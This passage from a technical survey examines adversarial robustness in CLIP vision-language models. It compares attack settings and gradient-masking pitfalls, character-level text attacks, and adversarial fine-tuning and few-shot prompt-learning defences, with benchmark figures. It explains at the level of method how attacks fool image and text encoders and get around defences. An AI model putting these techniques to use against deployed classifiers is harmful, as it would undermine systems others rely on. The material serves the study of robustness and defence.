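The perturbation needed to fool CLIP was four to ten times smaller than the one needed to fool the other models. Some of this difference may come from CLIP's lower clean accuracy, if images it already misclassified were counted as needing no perturbation. Repeated gradient steps at 8/255 left every model with at most 2.1% accuracy.

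CLIP did relatively better when the attacker computed perturbations on a different model, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. These perturbations lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 by about 6 to 8 points and that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by about 20 to 28, probably because the ImageNet-trained model is more similar to the ResNet-152. This gives CLIP users little protection, because an attacker can use CLIP's own public weights instead.

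### When are two robustness figures comparable?

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rank models only when the task, budget type, budget size, attack settings, test images and scoring rule are all the same. Papers on CLIP often differ in several of these. The table lists PGD settings from four papers: the one by Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026).

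| Source | Encoder | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, light setting | ViT-B/32 | 2 | 1/255 |
| *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, stronger setting | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 2/255 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, main zero-shot test | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 1/255 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, larger encoder | ViT-B/16 | 100 | 4/255 |
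| *Diversifying Counterattacks* | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 4/255 |
| *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* | Vision Transformers | 100 | 4/255 |
| *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* | ResNets | 10 | 4/255 |

The number of restarts can matter as much as the number of steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues attacked their own defended model with 100-step PGD at 1/255. Running the attack eight times instead of once cut the model's accuracy by about 30 points on OxfordPets, to 54.9%, and by about 20 points on DTD, to 37.8%. The model classifies random variations of each image, so some of this drop may come from giving it more chances to make a mistake.

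Attacks with the same name can also differ between papers. Standard AutoAttack has four parts, but *ATAC* (2025) uses a version with six, and Liu, Liu and colleagues use only the two based on Auto-PGD. For the CW attack, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* limits the perturbation's overall length, while Liu, Liu and colleagues limit the change to each pixel value. Shifting every value by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5, about the same as moving just two values across their entire range, but a limit of 1/255 per value would allow only the first change.

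A model's accuracy before the attack depends partly on the prompts. ViT-B/32 scores 63.40% on clean ImageNet images in tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, who average 80 templates, and 59.69% in tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues. Some researchers also leave out images that a model misclassifies before the attack. If a model classifies 60% of clean images correctly, and 40% of those are still classified correctly under attack, its accuracy under attack is 24% by the usual definition, but 40% if only the initially correct images count.

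The biggest differences in measured accuracy can come from whether the attack is computed on the whole system, including the defence. Malik, Aremu and colleagues compute all their attacks on undefended CLIP and then test the resulting images on the defended system. This measures accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, which is usually higher than accuracy against one who does.

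The choice of model used to compute the perturbations may explain why two published results differ for FARE, an image encoder trained on attacked images. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that its average accuracy falls from 48.55% to 17.39% at 1/255. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports a fall from 48.0% to only 46.2% at 4/255, although the allowed perturbation is four times as large. The encoders and datasets may differ, but a more likely explanation is that the second attack computed its perturbations on the original CLIP and not on FARE's own weights.

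### When the gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction. A gradient-based attack then fails, and the model appears robust even though harmful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

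A defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded version the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. But with a budget of 4/255, an attacker could still move about half of the values to a neighbouring level. Athalye and colleagues get around such defences by keeping the rounding when they compute the prediction but ignoring it for the gradient.

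Randomness also hides gradients, because a step that works for one random draw may fail for the next. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over several draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this when attacking R-TPT, a defence that combines predictions from random views of the image. With four draws per step instead of one, R-TPT's zero-shot accuracy on Caltech101 at 1/255 fell from 51.27% to 45.80%.

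Very large scores can mask gradients by making the model too confident. Defensive distillation, an early defence, seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that it blocked these attacks by enlarging the scores that enter the softmax. They changed a standard attack by shrinking the scores and making two other small adjustments. The modified attack made the model classify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a chosen wrong digit, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

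Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking: one large step does more damage than many small ones, an attack without gradients beats one with them, a larger perturbation budget doesn't lower accuracy, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. Undefended CLIP shows neither of the first two signs, since repeated gradient steps do more damage than either FGSM or NES. A defended model could still have gradient masking even if it shows none of them.

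Even at a fixed perturbation budget, the choice of attack can change whether a defence appears to work. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested TTC, a prediction-time defence, against seven combinations of attack and goal at a budget of 4/255. TTC's accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 25.4%, while undefended CLIP never exceeded 0.1%. Testing only the weakest of these attacks would have suggested that TTC improves accuracy under attack by about 25 points.

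### Changing the text instead

In ordinary zero-shot classification, the user writes the class descriptions, so an attacker can change only the image. But image search and content filters may encode text that other people write. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested attacks on text by using CLIP's text encoder to sort news articles from the AG-News dataset by topic. Their attacker could insert, delete or replace one character in each text. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7% for ViT-L/14 and from 67.3% to 35.8% for the larger ViT-g/14. With four character changes, ViT-L/14's accuracy was close to zero.

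Characters can't change by small amounts, so attacking text needs a different kind of search from attacking images. Charmer, the attack used here, first scores the possible positions for an edit, then tries every character at the 20 most promising ones. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 100, this takes about 2,400 trials, compared with roughly 40,000 to try every character at every position. Unlike with images, trying every possibility would be feasible, and it would give the exact worst-case accuracy for one-character changes.

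The same researchers also attacked image search on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They changed each query to bring its vector closer to that of an unrelated text, but allowed no edits that created a new English word. With ViT-L/14, the right image ranked first for 49.1% of the original queries, 37.3% after one character was changed and 30.7% after two.

LEAF aims to make the text encoder more robust by training it to give an altered sentence nearly the same vector as the original. It replaces Charmer with a faster search that tries 50 random positions and then 50 random characters at the most harmful position. LEAF raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on AG-News under a one-character attack from 44.7% to 60.1%, while its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.4% to 73.4%.

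Making one encoder robust did not protect the other. With LEAF's text encoder and the original image encoder, ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 was still 0.0%. With a robust image encoder and the original text encoder, AG-News accuracy under attack was 44.5%, almost the same as with the original image encoder. Using both robust encoders gave 46.0% on ImageNet and 63.2% on AG-News, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the image and the text separately and did not test an attack that changes both at once.

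## Does adversarial training of the image encoder carry over to new tasks?

Training the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images also makes it somewhat harder to fool on other tasks, such as recognizing food, cars and textures. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 with AutoAttack at 1/255 on 14 datasets other than ImageNet. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under attack from 0.05% to 33.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.0% to 54.3%.

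### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the image encoder with weights θ, and y is whatever the image should match. For each batch, training first searches for perturbations that raise the loss while the weights are fixed, then holds those perturbations fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss. The search has to start again for every batch because an old perturbation may no longer work against the updated encoder.

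Most of the methods below take only two PGD steps per batch because a thorough search would be too slow. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the encoder, so an update with two steps takes about three times as much computation as in ordinary training.

The text encoder usually stays frozen, so a user can adversarially train the image encoder on ImageNet and then use it to classify flowers. Researchers call accuracy under attack on such a new task zero-shot adversarial robustness. The term "zero-shot" applies only to the new task, since the adversarial training uses more than 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images.

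### What should an attacked image match?

TeCoA, the first of these methods (2023), matches each attacked image to the text of its class. With p_θ(k | x) for the zero-shot probability of class k, its loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)$$

PMG-AFT (2024) adds guidance from the original CLIP, whose predictions are p₀:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PMG}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} + \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_0(x+\delta)\big) + \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

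The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The first KL term keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the original, and the second keeps the new model's predictions for attacked images close to its predictions for clean ones.

FARE (2024) uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the vector of the attacked image near the vector that the original encoder f₀ gives the clean image:

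$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|^2$$

TGA-ZSR (2024) uses the text vector of the correct class to map which parts of an image matter for that class. It then penalises differences between the attacked image's map and the map from the original CLIP.

Xing and colleagues retrained all four methods on ImageNet at 1/255 and compared them with their own, AdvFLYP. These are averages over the 14 other datasets, with attacks at 1/255:

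| ViT-B/32 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

The full version of AdvFLYP averages 38.39% over PGD, CW and AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure of 37.7% is a better guide to worst-case accuracy.

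TGA-ZSR's fall from 37.9% to 0.07% looks like gradient masking, but other groups did not find such a drop. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.8% for TGA-ZSR under PGD and 39.9% under AutoAttack, also at 1/255 after training on ImageNet. The collapse may come from one trained copy or one evaluation rather than the method.

### Captions and softer targets

AdvFLYP trains on a million image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet, and uses CLIP's original contrastive loss instead of cross-entropy. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together so that they match the wrong captions, and the model is then trained to match them to the right ones. The full version adds PMG-AFT's two KL terms and similar penalties on the distances between image vectors.

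The added KL penalties raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 37.4% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The added penalties on image vectors raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

Xing and colleagues attribute AdvFLYP's success to following CLIP's pre-training in both data and loss. Their other tests suggest that varied text matters most. Switching to the contrastive loss while keeping ImageNet and its class templates did not help. With the KL terms included, accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.3%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT. When a language model wrote a separate caption for every ImageNet image, the full method reached 36.9%. Web images and their captions added only another 0.8 points.

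AGFT also gives the encoder more to match than a single correct class, but it takes the extra information from CLIP's own predictions. The target for an attacked image is the set of probabilities that the original CLIP assigns to the clean image, in a softened form:

$$q_j = \frac{\exp(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),w_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),w_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AGFT}} = -\sum_j q_j \log p_\theta(j \mid x+\delta)$$

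With γ = 0.4 and τ = 1/180, the earlier similarities of 0.28 for cat and 0.25 for dog give targets of 90% and 10%, compared with 95% and 5% at CLIP's usual temperature. The encoder therefore learns that the photograph looks somewhat like a dog, which it could not learn from the label "cat" alone.

Soft targets account for most of AGFT's gain. In tests by Cui and colleagues on 15 datasets, including ImageNet, TeCoA scored 56.9% on clean images and 38.5% under 20-step PGD at 1/255. Using CLIP's unadjusted predictions as targets gave 61.0% and 45.1%, and tuning γ and τ raised these to 61.4% and 46.6%. The PGD results overstate AGFT's advantage, since its lead over PMG-AFT was 4.9 points under PGD but 2.7 under AutoAttack.

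### More text for each class

An attack that makes an image less similar to "a photo of a dog" may not make it less similar to a fuller description of a dog. Zhang, Huang and colleagues perturbed images of six animal classes to lower their similarity to the standard template (*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, 2026). All the images became less similar to the template, but only 64.8% also became less similar to descriptions written by a language model.

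Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks and trains against several descriptions at once. For each class, a language model writes candidates, and SAFT keeps the K whose text vectors are closest to that of the class name. With w_y^(m) for the text vector of description m, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAFT}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,w_y^{(m)}\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues combine this with the training loss of TGA-ZSR, so TGA-ZSR is the natural baseline. The main version, SAFT-L, takes its descriptions from a text-only language model, while SAFT-M uses a model that also sees example images. After training on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, SAFT-L averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 other datasets under 100-step PGD at 1/255, against 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack, its lead fell from 3.9 points to 1.2.

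Removing the filter on descriptions lowered SAFT-L's average accuracy under PGD to 33.6%. The evidence for using several descriptions instead of one is weaker. On Tiny-ImageNet and three other datasets, accuracy under attack was 50.3% with one description, 45.4% with four, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. Half of the ten settings did worse than TGA-ZSR, which averaged 47.1% on the same four datasets. These erratic results suggest that much of the difference is noise. Zhang and colleagues also used this comparison to choose five descriptions (K = 5), and three of its four datasets are among the 15 in the main test.

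Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, add broader classes instead. A wolf is also a canine and a mammal, and they found that encoders hardened only on the narrow classes were easy to attack at the broader levels. Their training looks for one perturbation that does harm at all levels together:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{l}{L+1}\Big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{(l)}$$

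Level 0 is the narrow class, and L = 5 is the broadest level, so the weights fall from 1 to 1/6. (The method also perturbs the text and trains the last layer of the text encoder.)

The method compares images and text inside a Poincaré ball, a space where distances grow towards the edge. In a ball of radius 1, a point halfway to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units away. Broad classes sit near the centre, and the many narrow classes have room to spread out near the edge.

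Under AutoAttack at 1/255, adding the broader classes in ordinary space raised TeCoA's average accuracy over 15 datasets only from 37.6% to 38.2%. Aligning the levels in the curved space gave 40.6%, and further terms that keep the vectors at their proper depth raised it to 42.7%. The hierarchy therefore helps mainly when combined with the curved space. Using one perturbation for all levels took only 4% longer than attacking the narrow classes alone, while using a separate perturbation for each level doubled the training time and gave a worse result.

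### Why these results do not form one ranking

The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, from the tests of the three other new methods. All three use ViT-B/32 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 in training and testing. The first two tests average over the same 15 datasets, including ImageNet, and the third leaves out its training set.

| Test | Training set | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | Another earlier method | New method |
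|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGFT | ImageNet | 56.9 / 37.0 | 59.2 / 40.1 | TGA-ZSR 55.1 / 39.9 | 61.4 / 42.8 |
| Hierarchical training | ImageNet | 52.6 / 37.6 | 57.4 / 38.1 | FARE 59.7 / 37.2 | 62.1 / 42.7 |
| SAFT-L | Tiny-ImageNet | 43.1 / 23.6 | 37.4 / 26.7 | TGA-ZSR 54.6 / 28.9 | 55.3 / 30.1 |

TeCoA's clean accuracy differs by more than four points between the first two tests, even though the encoder, training set and test sets are the same, so a gap of 0.1 points between AGFT and hierarchical training is meaningless.

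FARE's accuracy varies even more, from 21.0% under AutoAttack in the tests by Xing and colleagues to 37.2% in those by Dong and colleagues. Part of the reason seems to be how the two studies attacked small images. On CIFAR-10, undefended CLIP's accuracy was 0.8% under ten PGD steps in the first study and 10.6% under twenty steps in the second, although more steps should have lowered it. CIFAR-10's images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker who has to perturb them before CLIP enlarges them controls 3,072 values instead of 150,528, which might explain the difference.

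The choice of training set can also reverse the ranking of methods. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet for one pass, PMG-AFT was the most robust method under PGD, with 32.8% accuracy against 31.7% for SAFT-M. SAFT-M was much more accurate on clean images, at 63.7% against 55.0%.

Little robustness remains when the attack budget is larger than in training. In SAFT's tests, models trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 were attacked with 100-step PGD at 4/255. Average accuracy over the 15 unseen datasets was 2.31% for TeCoA, 6.47% for PMG-AFT, 7.13% for TGA-ZSR and 8.65% for SAFT-L. Even SAFT-L's average depends on a few easy datasets. It scored 43.4% on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, but no more than 2.1% on nine of the other datasets.

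### Where does the clean accuracy go?

Training at a larger budget gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy further. When Cui and colleagues trained AGFT at 4/255 instead of 1/255, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 8.9% to 25.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 61.4% to 49.5%. The same change lowered TeCoA's clean accuracy from 56.9% to 38.2%.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet, even without attacks. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unattacked ImageNet images, average clean accuracy on the other 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. With 100,000 image-caption pairs from the web, it was 62.1%. The choice of data matters most for specialised classes. On StanfordCars, TeCoA lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 34.1%, while the full AdvFLYP, which trains on web images and captions, lowered it only to 48.1%.

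Cui and colleagues blame the hard labels, which train the encoder to treat every wrong class as equally wrong. They compared each hardened model's top five classes with the original CLIP's. On clean images, the overlap (shared classes divided by all classes in either list) was 48% for TeCoA and 62% for AGFT. In their tests, soft targets recovered about four of the nine points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost.

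Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss. AdvFLYP trains on web data, which did no harm without attacks, yet its full version still loses six points. On the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A, clean accuracy fell from 29.7% to 12.3% with PMG-AFT and to 13.3% with AdvFLYP, so overfitting to ImageNet can't be the main reason there. Much of the loss probably comes from robustness itself. An encoder that must ignore every small change an attacker could make may also have to ignore fine details that help it recognise difficult images.

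### Adversarial training from the start

All of these methods repair a model after pre-training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image encoder on attacked images throughout pre-training, using DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion image-text pairs. Their model, ΔCLIP, uses the contrastive loss inside the min-max objective, as AdvFLYP later did, together with a captioning loss. They trained the text encoder on clean data before freezing it.

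The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE models also trained at 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 76.6 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 19.8 / 3.0 |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 2.6 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8 / 60.0 | 63.3 / 42.9 | 46.1 / 21.6 |

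ΔCLIP was 17 points more accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet under attack, even though TeCoA and FARE were trained on ImageNet's training images and ΔCLIP was not. Its lead on ObjectNet was almost 30 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of early adversarial training, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, more data and additional machine-written captions. The data may also explain some of its lower clean accuracy. A ViT-L/14 trained without adversarial training on a different set of 400 million web image-text pairs scores 46.5% on clean ImageNet-A, about the same as ΔCLIP.

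The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Wang, Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation to pre-training that already needs a lot. They reduced the total by starting with images of 112 by 112 pixels, which have 64 patches to process, and two attack steps. They moved to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 576 patches, and four steps only at the end. Their approach still requires a well-funded laboratory, while AGFT's ten passes over ImageNet ran on two consumer graphics cards.

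Most users would therefore download an adversarially trained encoder instead of training one. Several few-shot methods start from such an encoder, including PEPT, a prompt-search method that Cui and colleagues note depends on weights from adversarial fine-tuning. When the encoder comes from TeCoA or PMG-AFT, a "16-shot" robustness result also relies on more than a million labelled ImageNet images, and the encoder already had some of the measured robustness before few-shot adaptation.

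## Can a few images per class make CLIP robust to attack?

Training on sixteen labelled images per class can make CLIP much more accurate under attack, but training on one image per class gives little protection and can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The prompt-learning method FAP is typical. With ViT-B/32 and a perturbation budget of 1/255, zero-shot CLIP averages 4.3% accuracy under attack on the 11 standard datasets, while FAP with 16 images per class averages 34.6%. With one image per class, FAP averages only 7.9% under attack and 35.4% on unaltered images, where zero-shot CLIP averages 61.9%.

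### Ordinary adaptation under attack

Few-shot methods that train only on clean images hardly change CLIP's accuracy under attack. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* tested CLIP-LoRA, which trains low-rank updates to both encoders, as an undefended baseline with ViT-B/16 on eight datasets. As the training set grew from one to sixteen images per class, average clean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.0%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD with a stated budget of 2 (presumably 2/255) rose only from 8.3% to 10.0%.

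The averages combine gains on some datasets with losses on others. On Flowers102, accuracy under attack rose from 3.2% to 13.1% as clean accuracy approached 98%. On OxfordPets, accuracy under attack fell from 17.2% to 7.1%, although clean accuracy stayed at 92%. An ordinary support set contains no attacked images, so the training loss doesn't limit how far a small perturbation can move the image vector.

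### Learning only the words

The remedy that takes the least compute keeps both encoders frozen and learns the words around the class name, as CoOp does, but trains on attacked images. AdvPT, introduced in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023), trains text prompts to match the image encoder's vectors for attacked images. Since the image encoder never changes, a user can compute these vectors once and store them.

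Learning text alone has a basic limitation. Let f be the vector of a clean image and d the shift that an attack causes. The true class y still beats class j if

$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot f + (w_y - w_j)\cdot d > 0$$

A new prompt changes the text vectors w_y and w_j but not the shifts d an attacker can produce. It therefore helps only if it separates classes along directions in which attacks move the image vector relatively little. If a prompt doubles both the first term and the amount the second subtracts from it, the attack still succeeds.

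Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed CoOp, tested how much learned text prompts improve the robustness of OpenAI's original ViT-B/32 in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*. Their baseline, AdvTP, trains 16 context vectors on attacked images. Under 100-step PGD at 1/255, its average accuracy was 3.8% with one image per class and 6.4% with sixteen, compared with 4.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Accuracy on unaltered images was 60.7% at sixteen shots, so the prompts could still classify them, but they couldn't compensate for an image encoder that small perturbations easily disrupt.

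*One Prompt Word Is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan et al., 2024) introduced Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), which gets much better results from text prompts because it starts from an image encoder that TeCoA has already trained on attacked ImageNet images. APT then applies the same min-max objective but updates only the context vectors.

The training attack is computed against text descriptions of the classes, and the simplest choice is a fixed hand-written prompt. But as the learned prompt moves away from it, the perturbations target text that the classifier no longer uses. APT can instead recompute the attack for every batch against the current learned prompt, which an attacker with full access would also target. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes this version. A more aggressive variant perturbs the prompt vectors as well as the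 image, which takes more computation.

Li, Guan and colleagues tested APT on 15 datasets, with training sets ranging from one image per class to all the available data. Learning a single word, a vector of 512 numbers, raised clean accuracy by an average of 13 points over hand-written prompts, and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points. These gains are large for such a small change, but the learned word doesn't make CLIP robust by itself. Adversarial training on more than a million labelled images had already achieved most of the reduction in the shift d.

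Later tests by Chen and colleagues help separate the two contributions. They adapted to half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and measured accuracy on those same classes under 100-step PGD at 4/255. The TeCoA encoder with hand-written prompts scored 44.5% on clean images and 14.6% under attack, while APT scored 58.6% and 27.4%. Better clean accuracy explains only part of this gain, because APT also kept nearly half of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with about a third for TeCoA. With one image per class, however, APT's robust accuracy on the full datasets was only about one point higher than TeCoA's.

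### Prompts in both encoders

FAP (Few-shot Adversarial Prompt learning), proposed by Zhou and colleagues, starts from the original CLIP and learns prompts for both encoders. It adds two trainable vectors to the input of each of the first nine layers of the image encoder and computes the text prompts from these vectors with trainable linear maps. MaPLe does the reverse, computing image prompts from text prompts.

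Each training step begins with a two-step PGD attack, which looks for a perturbation that changes CLIP's predictions as much as possible. With x̃ for the attacked image, f and f̃ for the clean and attacked image vectors, and p for the predicted probabilities, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p(x),y) + \lambda\,\big(\cos(f,\tilde f)+1\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

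The first term trains CLIP to classify the clean image correctly, and the KL divergence term trains it to bring its predictions for the attacked image closer to those for the clean one. Separating these goals matters when CLIP initially performs poorly on a dataset, because a few attacked images may be too hard to learn from directly.

The factor in front of the divergence is more surprising, since it lowers the loss when the clean and attacked image vectors move apart. Suppose CLIP gives a clean photograph a 95% probability of being a cat and the attacked version only 27%, with dog as the other class. The divergence is then about 1.06. The second term is 2.02λ if the two image vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but only 1.59λ if their similarity is 0.5. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the predictions any more alike.

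Zhou and colleagues argue that without this factor, the model can reduce its loss by making the training perturbations nearly harmless, which teaches it little about stronger ones. They want the vectors for clean and perturbed images to stay distinguishable while the text prompts learn to give both the same label.

### How robustness grows with the number of images

The table gives their averages over the 11 datasets for ViT-B/32. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255. AdvVP trains only image prompts, including a border around the picture, and uses hand-written text. AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe train prompts in both encoders using only attacked images, but only AdvMaPLe links the two sets of prompts.

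| Method | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTP | 52.0 / 3.8 | 52.9 / 4.3 | 56.4 / 4.6 | 58.7 / 5.7 | 60.7 / 6.4 |
| AdvVP | 32.8 / 14.0 | 32.9 / 13.2 | 34.1 / 13.1 | 34.0 / 13.8 | 33.6 / 14.3 |
| AdvVLP | 28.5 / 9.0 | 37.2 / 14.2 | 46.7 / 18.8 | 56.6 / 26.6 | 58.6 / 30.8 |
| AdvMaPLe | 28.2 / 8.6 | 34.2 / 12.4 | 44.1 / 18.1 | 54.7 / 25.8 | 64.2 / 33.0 |
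| FAP | 35.4 / 7.9 | 48.2 / 14.1 | 53.4 / 19.6 | 62.2 / 29.5 | 65.3 / 34.6 |

FAP is less accurate on clean images than zero-shot CLIP, which scores 61.9%, until it has eight images per class. With four images per class, it loses more than eight points of clean accuracy and gains 15 points under attack. With sixteen, it beats zero-shot CLIP both on clean images and under attack, though its clean accuracy is still far below the 80% or more that ordinary few-shot methods reach with the slightly better ViT-B/16.

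AdvVP has the highest robust accuracy at one shot, but this is partly a sign of failure. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, it scored 9.9% on clean images and 9.8% under attack. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score about the same on both, because no perturbation can change its prediction. AdvVP also learns almost nothing from additional images.

Results with few images depend heavily on which images the user draws. On OxfordPets with four shots, FAP's clean accuracy averaged 42.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points. With eight shots, it averaged 79.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A robust accuracy averaged over datasets can therefore combine successful runs with runs that failed almost completely.

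Zhou and colleagues examined one such failure on the texture dataset DTD with eight images per class. Training on attacked images alone stalled soon after it began. Adapting the prompts to clean images first, then to attacked ones, improved both clean and robust accuracy. FAP's clean-image loss is meant to achieve the same thing in a single run.

Even with sixteen images per class, robustness varies greatly by dataset. FAP's accuracy under attack was 67.3% on Caltech101 and 61.5% on Flowers102, but 19.2% on StanfordCars and 8.0% on aircraft models. Robustness is hard to achieve when classes differ only in fine details.

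### Which part of FAP helps?

An ablation by Zhou and colleagues adapts CLIP to half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class. These are the results on those classes:

| Training loss | Clean | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 58.0 | 30.1 |
| Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images | 48.2 | 26.6 |
| Clean cross-entropy with KL divergence | 71.2 | 37.7 |
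| The same, with separated image vectors (FAP) | 70.6 | 39.2 |

Simply adding clean images to the usual adversarial loss made both figures worse. Replacing the hard label on the attacked image with the divergence produced most of FAP's advantage. Separating the image vectors added 1.5 points under attack, but FAP's standard deviation across runs in the same kind of test is 2.2 points, so the evidence for this unusual term is weak.

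The direction of the link between prompts matters only with the new loss. Reversing it changed AdvMaPLe's robust accuracy from 30.7% to 30.1%, but raised robust accuracy from 35.3% to 39.2% with FAP's loss. Zhou and colleagues found that with text-to-image links, training can reach a useless solution in which clean and attacked predictions agree because the text prompts no longer separate the classes. The divergence between the two sets of predictions is then almost zero, while the loss on clean images stays high.

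Raising the weight λ from 1 to 2.5 increased robust accuracy from 36.3% to 41.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.0% to 68.4%. Raising it further to 3.5 lowered both.

### One per cent of ImageNet

FAP can also learn from a few images per ImageNet class and then classify other datasets without further training. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 images per class, or 1.25% of the training set, and compared it with a larger version of AdvVP trained on all of ImageNet. Accuracies are averages over the downstream datasets.

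| Method | Share of ImageNet | Training time | Clean | PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 1.25% | 0.65 days | 42.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvVP | 100% | 49.9 days | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| FAP | 1.25% | 0.71 days | 48.2 | 25.1 |
| FAP, deeper prompts | 2.49% | 1.43 days | 49.9 | 25.4 |

This supports the claim that FAP matches earlier zero-shot robustness with about 1% of the data, but only in comparison with other prompt-based methods and only under PGD. When the same researchers used two of AutoAttack's four attacks at 1/255, FAP and AdvMaPLe both averaged 17.4% including ImageNet. The 16-shot AdvVP scored 12.5%, close to its PGD result, so the stronger attack hurt FAP much more than AdvVP. The comparison has no AutoAttack result for the version of AdvVP trained on all of ImageNet, and we can't assume it would fall as far as FAP did.

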